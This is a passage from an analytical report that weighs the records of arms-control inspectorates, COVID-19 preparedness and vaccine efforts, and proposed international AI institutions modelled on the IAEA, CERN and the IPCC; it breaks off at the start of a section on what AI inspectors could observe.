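The board responded by telling the IAEA to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which governments declare more of their activities, such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. It also lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and sample surfaces for traces of uranium, which can reveal undeclared work. More than 140 countries now have such an agreement, but it is voluntary. Syria had none when it secretly built a reactor, which the IAEA largely missed until Israel bombed the site in 2007.

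Inspectors later had strong powers in Iraq, and in early 2003 they reported no evidence of active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes, contradicting the American government. The United States invaded anyway, and the inspectors turned out to be right.

### North Korea and Iran

The IAEA did some of its best detective work in North Korea, but the case ended in the agency's worst result. In 1992, soon after inspections began, chemical analysis showed that the country had probably separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme for eight years, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

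North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, and the agency has since depended on satellite images and public information. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that builders began a new extension at the Yongbyon nuclear complex in mid-September 2026 and had finished the outside by late October. Satellite images let the IAEA follow construction but not measure how much uranium the plant produces.

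Until recently, the IAEA had unusually precise knowledge about Iran. The agency put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

The IAEA lost track of that stock in June 2025. On 12 June its board ruled that Iran had broken its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined later. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

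Iran suspended cooperation after the attacks, though inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by that autumn, according to Grossi's statement to the board (IAEA, 2025). The inspectors stopped all work in the country when a new war began in February 2026. Since then they have inspected only the Bushehr power station, according to Grossi's June statement (IAEA, 2026) and *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

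On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. After the previous referral, the council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), a similar response is unlikely now because Russia and China oppose the referral and can veto any action.

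Iran's government blames the American and Israeli attacks for its refusal to admit inspectors, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks help explain the refusal, but not Iran's earlier failure to account for uranium traces that inspectors found at undeclared sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes a report in which the IAEA now says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material. Members of Iran's parliament have also debated leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

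The inspectors knew how much uranium there was until other people stopped them from checking, so it would be unfair to count its loss simply as their failure. But a government choosing a model for a new inspectorate needs to know how the whole system performs, including the Security Council. Iran's experience may also have made other countries warier of inspectors, since its enemies bombed the plants it had declared.

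### Does the treaty reduce the spread of nuclear weapons?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, which seems a great success for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors. CSIS says no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards.

Sceptics reply that countries join because they don't want nuclear weapons anyway. The small number of nuclear-armed states has other good explanations too. Allies such as Japan and West Germany had American protection, so they had less need for a bomb of their own. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for their defence, to stop work towards nuclear weapons. Fear of attack may deter others, since Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Weapons programmes are also expensive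 and difficult. Libya bought enrichment equipment on the black market but had got little of it working when it gave up its programme in 2003.

Another theory is that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep their own allies from getting nuclear weapons. CSIS doubts that this is the full explanation, because France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the Cold War, and members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

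Statistical studies disagree on whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has reduced proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes a count of 13 studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Researchers have few cases to work with and often don't know when a secret programme began or ended, so reclassifying a handful of countries can change the result.

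The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to answer the sceptics' objection in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had been about as likely to ratify. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members.

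Fuhrmann and Lupu's study is the best statistical evidence that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works, but countries that want a bomb have reason to hide it, so two countries that look alike in the data can have quite different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS nevertheless thinks the treaty's true effect may be impossible to identify. The comparison between members and non-members also depends on data from earlier decades, because only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.

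Some countries may also have joined the treaty sincerely and later had leaders who wanted a bomb. The treaty could restrain those leaders, because expelling inspectors would alert other countries to their plans. A study that measures only what a country wanted when it joined would miss this effect.

Even if the treaty has a large effect, inspections may not account for most of it, since membership also brings access to civilian nuclear technology and pressure from other members. Case histories give better evidence about inspections themselves. Iraq and Syria built secret facilities, and North Korea expelled the inspectors before it tested a bomb. These cases suggest that inspections make it hard to misuse a declared plant, which is useful because a country with a large civilian industry would otherwise have an easy route to a bomb. Inspections are much less reliable against a government willing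 to build in secret or leave the treaty.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, and its members set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to enforce it. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors watched the destruction plants at work and checked the quantities until the United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023.

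The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has verified the removal of more weapons than any other inspectorate. But the countries that owned the weapons did most of the work and paid most of the cost. The United States originally expected to finish by 1994 for about $2 billion, but spent roughly $40 billion. The OPCW's achievement was to give other countries good reason to believe that the declared weapons were gone.

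As in Iraq, the declarations were not necessarily complete. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017. Five months later, somebody used a nerve agent to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. The convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of almost any site in another member's territory, but no member used this power in the convention's first 25 years.

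Syria was the hardest case. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb it. Within a year, despite the civil war, an international operation had removed the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria declared. The threat of force probably explains why Syria joined, but the OPCW deserves credit for acting quickly.

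Syrian forces went on using chemical weapons. UN and OPCW investigators blamed them for a sarin attack in April 2017, and Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigation. In 2018 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to let the OPCW itself identify who was responsible for attacks in Syria. No single country could veto that decision, which makes the voting rule worth copying. But the members' penalty, suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021, was weak. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites to examine beyond the about 26 that the old government had declared.

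### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty, then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on infected meat.

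Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the arrangement broke down within a few years.

*Our WMD treaties are working* argues that treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have curbed their spread and use, some more than others. This claim is hard to defend for the Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew after the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention may have had more effect on countries with less interest in such weapons, but this is difficult to know without inspections.

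Inspectors might have missed the Soviet programme too, because many of its laboratories also did civilian work. But UN inspectors did find a biological programme in Iraq in the 1990s. They discovered that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq could not account for much of this material and admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. However, the inspectors had sweeping powers over a defeated country under sanctions, and few governments would accept such powers voluntarily.

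### Paying to dismantle Soviet weapons

The United States tried a different approach when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Two senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, persuaded Congress to let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The resulting Cooperative Threat Reduction programme paid for equipment, secure storage and contractors, much as an aid agency would.

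Over about two decades, the programme helped to deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and destroy more than 900 long-range missiles. It also helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to give up the weapons they had inherited. These totals have the same weakness as the ratings of aid projects, because Russia had already agreed to remove many of the weapons under arms control treaties. The programme probably made more difference where a government lacked the money or equipment to act. In 1994, for example, an American team removed about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium from a poorly guarded factory in Kazakhstan.

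The Defense Department knew missiles well but was new to this kind of aid, and it made mistakes familiar to aid agencies. It was slow to spend the money at first and favoured American suppliers. It later spent almost $100 million on a Russian plant to dispose of rocket fuel, without a binding promise that Russia would supply the fuel. Russia used the fuel to launch satellites instead, and the plant stood idle.

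A department that had spent decades preparing to fight the Soviet Union became good at dismantling Soviet weapons. Its technical knowledge carried over well because the weapons were similar, and the governments it helped mostly wanted them gone. As relations worsened, Russia let the main agreement expire in 2013 and ended most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security at the end of 2014.

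## Tests of prediction in the COVID-19 pandemic

Researchers usually judge organisations after the outcome is known. The COVID-19 pandemic let them test predictions made beforehand, because experts had published ratings of each country's preparedness for an epidemic a few months before it began. The pandemic also forced organisations with good records to take on new tasks at short notice, which tested whether success at one task carries over to others.

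### The Global Health Security Index

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, two American organisations that work on biological threats, published the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100. According to the Center for Health Security's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index finds no country is prepared for epidemics*, researchers answered 140 questions about each country using only public information. The questions covered six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating the sick, following international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability and infrastructure.

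The average score on the first Global Health Security Index was slightly over 40, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and led four of the six categories, but ranked 19th for risk environment. Britain came second with 77.9 and the Netherlands third with 75.6. New Zealand tied for 35th with 54.0.

The index predicted poorly in the first comparisons with COVID-19 outcomes. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 mostly rich countries by their reported cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to 15 May 2020. New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd, Britain 35th and the Netherlands last. The index had rated the United States highest. Given regression to the mean, we would expect the top-rated country to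 finish somewhat below first, but not near the bottom.

This was a crude test, because countries that test more people find more cases and only some countries were past their first peak. The data also included an impossible recovery rate of 124% for New Zealand.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) covered more of the world and found a correlation of 0.31 between index scores and reported deaths per million people. Countries rated as better prepared tended to report somewhat more deaths. The result was similar for the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment that the WHO organises.

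Timing accounts for part of this. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between scores and death rates in Britain and the larger European Union countries was 0.52 early in the pandemic. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, as one would expect if preparedness helped. The virus reached some well-connected countries first, and others had their worst waves later, so an evaluation in May 2020 would have reached the opposite conclusion from one a year later.

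### Preparedness and trust

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) carried out a much more careful test in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in *The Lancet*. They used estimates for 177 countries up to September 2021 to study separately how many people caught the virus and what share of infected people died. They first adjusted both outcomes for things that governments could hardly change during a pandemic, such as the age of the population, national income and the seasons. Then they tested 28 possible explanations, including the index and its categories, hospital beds, health spending, corruption and trust.

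Neither the index nor the Joint External Evaluation was meaningfully associated with either outcome. Countries where people trusted their government and one another more had fewer infections, though not fewer deaths per infection. If the link is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 40% of infections worldwide. Raising trust in government in the same way would have prevented about 13%.

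Those figures are not a reliable estimate of how much a campaign to build trust would help. Trust between people was lower in countries with more inequality and corruption, which may account for some of its apparent effect. People under authoritarian governments may also be unwilling to tell pollsters that they distrust the government. Both kinds of trust, together with background factors such as income and the seasons, explained only about 40% of the variation in infection rates.

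Bollyky and colleagues add that the preparedness measures were meant to identify gaps a government could fill, such as a shortage of laboratories, not to predict outcomes. That is a fair defence of the index, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know which countries will cope best.

### Correcting for age and missing deaths

In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) thought earlier studies had measured the wrong thing. Countries with good laboratories and records detect more of their COVID-19 deaths, and countries that score high on the index tend to have more older people, who were much more likely to die if infected. Both effects made prepared countries look worse than they were.

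To deal with missing deaths, they used excess deaths, meaning the number of deaths above what would have been normal without a pandemic. To deal with age, they calculated a ratio for each of 183 countries:

ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected at American death rates

A country's expected deaths are the number it would have had if people in each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate for that age. Suppose two countries of the same size each have 20,000 excess deaths. At American rates, the older country would have had 40,000 deaths and the younger one 10,000. Their ratios of excess to expected deaths are 0.5 and 2, so the older country did four times as well.

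Before the age adjustment, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. Afterwards it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. The relationship remained when Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for national income. The United States still did badly, with the 41st lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries.

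The choice of death estimates mattered as much as the age adjustment. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they used estimates from the WHO or *The Economist* instead, the relationship disappeared. They point out that those two sources rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, which could hide the benefits of preparedness. But many countries don't record all their deaths, so the institute had to estimate some of them from other national characteristics. If those characteristics overlap with what the index measures, the institute's model could have produced part of the correlation.

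There are two other reasons to be cautious about the study. It mainly used the index's 2021 edition, which was published after the pandemic began, although the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results. According to the GHS Index website, the research team also included staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped make the index.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, used only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records, so they did not have to rely on estimates. They compared deaths in each year with the number expected from earlier trends. Countries with higher index scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the relationship mostly disappeared when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. Each group was small, so they could have missed a modest relationship.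 Still, the result suggests that the index mainly distinguishes richer, better-run countries from the rest.

| Study | Outcome it measured | Relation with higher index scores |
|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Reported deaths per million, early 2020 | More deaths |
| Goldschmidt | Reported death rates in larger European countries | More deaths at first, fewer by July 2021 |
| Bollyky and colleagues | Infections, and deaths per infection | No meaningful relation |
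| Ledesma and colleagues | Excess deaths, without adjusting for age | No clear relation |
| Ledesma and colleagues | Excess deaths adjusted for age, Seattle estimates | Fewer deaths |
| Ledesma and colleagues | Excess deaths adjusted for age, WHO or *Economist* estimates | No relation |
| Jang and colleagues | Excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, from complete records | Fewer deaths overall, but little relation among similar economies |

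Other studies disagree in much the same way. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 of them in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19*. Seven of the 12 that examined mortality found more deaths in countries with higher scores, but three of the four that examined transmission found less spread there. A briefing from PHCC, a New Zealand public health group, reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower mortality in countries with land borders but not in islands, which could keep the virus out by closing their borders even if their laboratories were modest.

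The risk environment was the only category that predicted fewer deaths with all three sets of estimates in the study by Ledesma and colleagues. It measures how well a country works in general, including how effective its government is, and little of it is specific to pandemics. This is some evidence that general competence carries over to emergencies. Specialised plans and laboratories may also have helped, but their effect was too small or inconsistent for these studies to establish. A donor could reasonably use the index to find countries that need help, but not to predict which of two rich governments would manage the next pandemic better.

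### COVAX

COVAX was a scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines jointly and share them fairly around the world. Its organisers were highly qualified. Gavi ran it with the WHO and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. Donors had rated Gavi third among 54 international institutions. UNICEF, which had delivered childhood vaccines for decades and worked with the WHO against polio, handled most of the shipping.

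In 2020 COVAX set out to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to protect the most vulnerable 20% of people in the countries taking part. It delivered fewer than half of them in that time:

| Date | Total doses delivered |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2021 | 600,000 (the first shipment, to Ghana) |
| End of June 2021 | About 90 million |
| End of September 2021 | About 310 million |
| Mid-January 2022 | 1 billion |
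| End of 2023, when COVAX closed | Almost 2 billion |

The first vaccine shipment reached Ghana 11 weeks after Britain began vaccinating. That was fast compared with earlier vaccines, which often took years to reach poor countries, but far too slow for the pandemic.

Evaluators mostly blamed competition for doses and a lack of early money. Rich governments signed contracts with manufacturers in mid-2020, while COVAX was still raising funds. An independent panel that reviewed the pandemic for the WHO's members concluded in May 2021 that COVAX could have secured more of the first doses with enough money at the start. COVAX also depended heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. India stopped most vaccine exports in March 2021, as infections surged at home, and did not resume them until the autumn. Donated doses filled part of the gap, but many arrived with little warning and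 close to their expiry dates.

Later evaluators also criticised the scheme's design. COVAX had hoped that rich countries would buy their vaccines through it, which would have given it more bargaining power. Its staff spent much time on arrangements for these countries, most of which relied on their own contracts instead.

Much of the organisers' experience carried over. They knew how to negotiate bulk contracts, arrange cold storage and ship vaccines to countries with weak health systems, and COVAX eventually supplied 146 countries and territories. Gavi credits COVAX with preventing at least 2.7 million deaths. But Gavi had built its record by buying established vaccines with money from rich governments. In 2021 those governments were competing with Gavi for doses and controlled who got them first, and Gavi had no experience of securing vaccines under those conditions.

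It is hard to say whether a different organisation would have done better. The African Union set up its own purchasing scheme, which ordered 220 million doses from Johnson & Johnson in March 2021 but received its first regular shipments only in August. This suggests that any late buyer would have struggled, and that the organisers' competence mattered less than their lack of money and power. Once vaccines became plentiful in 2022, COVAX was slowed because many countries had systems for vaccinating babies but not adults, and because fewer people wanted a vaccine after the worst waves had passed.

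### Operation Warp Speed

The American government, which had money, took a different approach in May 2020 by launching Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme of the health and defence departments. It aimed to have 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, the first of them by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, who had run vaccine development at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, led the science, and General Gustave Perna, who had managed the Army's supplies, led logistics.

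The programme supported six vaccines, two from each of three technologies, much as the Manhattan Project had pursued several ways to build a bomb. If each vaccine had a 40% chance of success, and their chances were independent, the chance of at least one success would have been about 95%. Using different technologies protected the programme against some kinds of failure, but all six vaccines trained the immune system to recognise the virus's spike protein, so they would all have failed if that approach did not work. If there had been a 20% chance of that happening, and each vaccine had a 50% chance of success otherwise, the chance of at least one success would have been about 79%.

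The government also placed large orders before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which assured companies of a buyer. Pfizer received an order for 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine. For several other vaccines, the government paid for factories and production while the trials were running. Companies normally wait for trial results before starting production because they risk making millions of useless doses. By accepting that financial risk, the government saved months without skipping the main safety and effectiveness trials.

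American regulators authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Johnson & Johnson's followed in February 2021. The vaccine programme had committed about $18 billion by late 2020. Congress had approved more than 100 times as much in economic relief in March 2020, so a vaccine that shortened the pandemic even slightly was well worth the price.

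Operation Warp Speed deserves only part of the credit for the first two COVID-19 vaccines. Pfizer took no US government money for development, and its German partner BioNTech had support from the German government. Scientists had already spent decades on the technology behind both vaccines. Moderna, a smaller company with no approved product, probably needed the programme more than Pfizer did.

The programme is also weaker evidence than it first appears that success carries over to unfamiliar work. A vaccine developer led vaccine development and an expert in military supply led the shipping, so both did work close to what they had done before. A government could copy this arrangement for other emergencies if the work can be split as neatly between specialists.

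Vaccinating people went much less smoothly. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020. By 30 December the government had distributed more than 12 million doses, but only about 2.8 million people had received a first dose. Shipping boxes to the states was familiar work for the Army, but state and local health departments had to find staff, book appointments and persuade people, and they had received only a few hundred million dollars to do it. Congress provided billions more in late December, and by April 2021 Americans were receiving about three million doses a day.

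Demand then fell, and by the end of 2021 about 62% of Americans had completed their first course, the lowest share in the G7. Portugal, which had developed no vaccine, had passed 80%. A country's success at inventing vaccines therefore does little to predict how many of its people will take them, and uptake probably depends more on trust.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in 2025, addresses some of COVAX's problems. Under its main proposal for sharing vaccines, laboratories would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to offer the WHO 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. The WHO would then have a claim on early doses without outbidding rich governments.

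None of this is in force. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they finish the annex that sets out the sharing system, and 60 of them must then ratify it. They missed their original target of May 2026. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September they were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and who should oversee it. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes, but one negotiator warned that the talks could lose momentum (Health Policy Watch, 2026, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*). In November Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

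Even a finished annex might not have protected COVAX's vaccine supply in 2021. A manufacturer can promise doses to the WHO, but its government can still block their export, as India did. The United States, where several of the most important manufacturers are based, left the WHO in January 2026.

### Vaccines in 100 days

CEPI aims to make safe, effective and accessible vaccines available within 100 days of a pandemic threat, according to its *Building Crisis-Ready Coalitions* (2026). By comparison, the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to its authorisation in Britain.

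A real epidemic tested these preparations in 2026. In May the WHO declared an international emergency over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire type of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. No approved vaccine existed. Lurie and Kelland (2026) report in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that within two weeks CEPI had funded three partners to develop vaccines. The Serum Institute took 14 days to make enough active ingredient for the first trials of an Oxford University vaccine. The first volunteers received doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

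Lurie and Kelland work for CEPI, which was asking for another $128 million, but they are frank about the limits of this achievement. A hundred days after the declaration, there was no approved vaccine, and researchers had yet to test whether any candidate prevented the disease. By 13 September there had been more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026).

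CEPI's earlier experience clearly carried over to the task most like it. CEPI already had contracts, laboratories and partners, and could adapt existing vaccine technologies to a new virus. But developing vaccines gave it no means of tracing patients' contacts in eastern Congo. Lurie and Kelland write that surveillance and contact tracing there were too weak to support an effective vaccination campaign even if a vaccine had been ready.

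CEPI is now seeking help from the armed forces, as Operation Warp Speed did. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026) announced a study with CEPI and the research institute RAND Europe on how defence and health bodies could pursue the 100-day goal together. In September 2026 Ethiopia, Norway and Britain pledged $240 million towards CEPI's plan for 2027 to 2031, according to CEPI (2026). Donors who want to stop outbreaks before a vaccine is ready will also need to pay for local health workers and laboratories.

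## Arguments from past institutions to new ones for AI

Nobody has a record of keeping advanced AI safe worldwide, so people who want an international body to do this draw on the records of institutions that did other work. They usually argue that an institution managed an earlier problem, that AI resembles that problem, and that governments should therefore copy the institution.

The argument from a past institution to a new one for AI assumes that the old institution succeeded, that the feature governments would copy caused the success, that AI resembles the old problem in whatever respect made that feature work, and that governments can adopt the feature now. For an AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA, this would require that inspections slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, that AI involves something inspectors could find and count, as they do with uranium, and that the leading countries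 would let them in. If each of the four claims has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only 24%. If any is false, the new body might still succeed, but the precedent would be no reason to expect it.

| Model | Feature to copy | Its old task | Its task with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Shared equipment under a treaty | Building machines for physics | Building safety tools, or advanced AI itself |
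| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Regular expert reports that governments approve | Advising governments that restrain polluters | Advising governments that restrain developers |
| IAEA | Inspections | Restraining states | Restraining states and companies |
| Manhattan Project | One authority with secrecy and a huge budget | Building a weapon | Building advanced AI before rivals do |
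| Human Genome Project | Quick publication of results | Building a shared record of human DNA | Building shared safety tools |
| Internet bodies | Specialised groups with common standards | Keeping networks connected and responding to attacks | Testing models and responding to incidents |

### An early list of options

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, compared four possible AI bodies to existing institutions. A commission to establish what experts agree on would resemble the IPCC. An organisation that set safety standards, and perhaps monitored compliance, would resemble the IAEA or the International Civil Aviation Organization. A partnership to spread access to AI would resemble Gavi or the Global Fund, and a joint safety research project would resemble CERN or ITER.

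These precedents have very mixed records. Donors rated Gavi third among 54 institutions, while ITER expects to start up 16 years later than it first planned. Ho and colleagues mainly used the precedents to show that governments already do this kind of work together, and that point holds even if some examples went badly. They also had doubts about their own options, since standards might not keep up with the technology, and a safety project might fail to get access to companies' models or draw safety researchers away from those companies.

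Governments have since made the most progress on the expert commission, which commits them to the least. In 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (World Internet Conference, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, 2025). Several countries also founded AI safety institutes, which test models, and linked them in a network. Nobody has yet set up an international inspectorate.

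### A laboratory or a panel

A "CERN for AI" can mean two things. Chatham House, a research institute in London, mostly discusses a laboratory that would study AI safety without building the most capable systems. Governments would pool money for computers, as CERN's members do for accelerators, and each would have one vote. Supporters such as the computer scientist Gary Marcus think it could do safety research on a scale beyond any one company or country. It could also produce things that companies have little reason to pay for, such as public tests of models' reliability.

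The main difficulty for an AI safety laboratory modelled on CERN would be access to the best models. CERN owns the world's most powerful collider, so physicists who need one go there. A safety laboratory would have to ask companies for their models, and they might refuse or impose conditions. Chatham House adds that good researchers may prefer to work where those models are. However, a new laboratory could probably expand its equipment faster than CERN could build a collider, because data centres consist of many identical processors.

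Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, doubts that governments would agree to such a laboratory. CERN's founders were near neighbours with similar aims, and they barred it from military work. Several members closed national physics laboratories and moved the money and staff to CERN. Frazier does not expect countries competing for an economic and military lead in AI to do the same. Britain weakened CERN's plans for fusion research in 1958, which supports this view.

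Frazier thinks an equivalent of the IPCC is more likely to work. The IPCC has volunteer experts summarise existing research rather than doing its own. Governments and other experts then comment on the drafts, and they made more than 142,000 comments on the fifth assessment. This arrangement costs little and lets scientists stay where they are, but it leaves the panel short of money. When the United States withdrew its support in 2017, the IPCC lost nearly half of its annual operating budget. Its assessments also come six or seven years apart, which would be far too slow for AI. Frazier therefore wants the AI version to work faster and spend more on experts and equipment, but those changes would make it less like the cheap, voluntary body that governments found easy to accept.

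Frazier argues more convincingly that governments would create such a panel than that it would reduce the danger. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped bring about the UN climate convention, but global carbon dioxide emissions kept rising. Although they might have risen faster without the panel, its good advice wasn't enough to stop them from rising. The ozone treaty's expert panels probably achieved more because they advised governments that had already agreed on a way to tighten the treaty's limits.

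The other kind of "CERN for AI" would build advanced models. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computers and researchers to compete with the United States and China. The plan's supporters note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than these two. That figure includes people who have moved to the United States or China, so the partnership would have to persuade many of them to leave. The main motive, according to a memo from Uppsala University (2026), is that mid-sized economies otherwise have to depend on foreign AI or risk falling behind.

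CERN's record is some evidence that such a partnership could build a good model, but not that it would restrain anyone else. A joint model might give its members more influence over safety rules, but it would also add another competitor to the race.

### Lessons from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language work, and followed up references. Each work had to engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations about AI. People who think the comparison is useless have less reason to write such a work, so the sample probably favours those who find it helpful.

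The 43 works cover the early years of nuclear technology, military strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz's main finding is that researchers use the analogy for more than finding institutions to copy. Some borrow concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction to AI, where the threat that rivals could sabotage its AI projects deters each power from seeking dominance. Others look for mistakes to avoid, or for evidence that governments have taken radical proposals seriously before.

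In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve the American lead. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that a country that is behind in AI won't accept an agreement that keeps it behind. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

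The Manhattan Project appeals to people who want their own country to reach advanced AI first. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a similar programme for AI that could match humans across most kinds of work. The original project is good evidence that a single authority with enough money can build a new technology quickly, but not that it can keep the technology to itself. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got round the project's security. According to Hatz, Ord concluded that developers should not leave safety work until just before they succeed, because rivals close behind would leave them little time for it.

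Critics often object that AI is too unlike nuclear weapons for the comparison to be useful. Hatz replies that the differences can be informative, since it is worth knowing why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair defence of using the analogy for warnings and ideas, but a government that wants to copy an institution needs a closer resemblance between the technologies. Researchers usually justify the comparison by saying that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do enormous harm. Even if so, inspections could work for one and fail for the other.

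### What AI inspectors could observe

In 2023 the leaders of the AI company OpenAI proposed an international body like the IAEA. Many researchers have since discussed the idea, but Hatz found that most stressed its limits.

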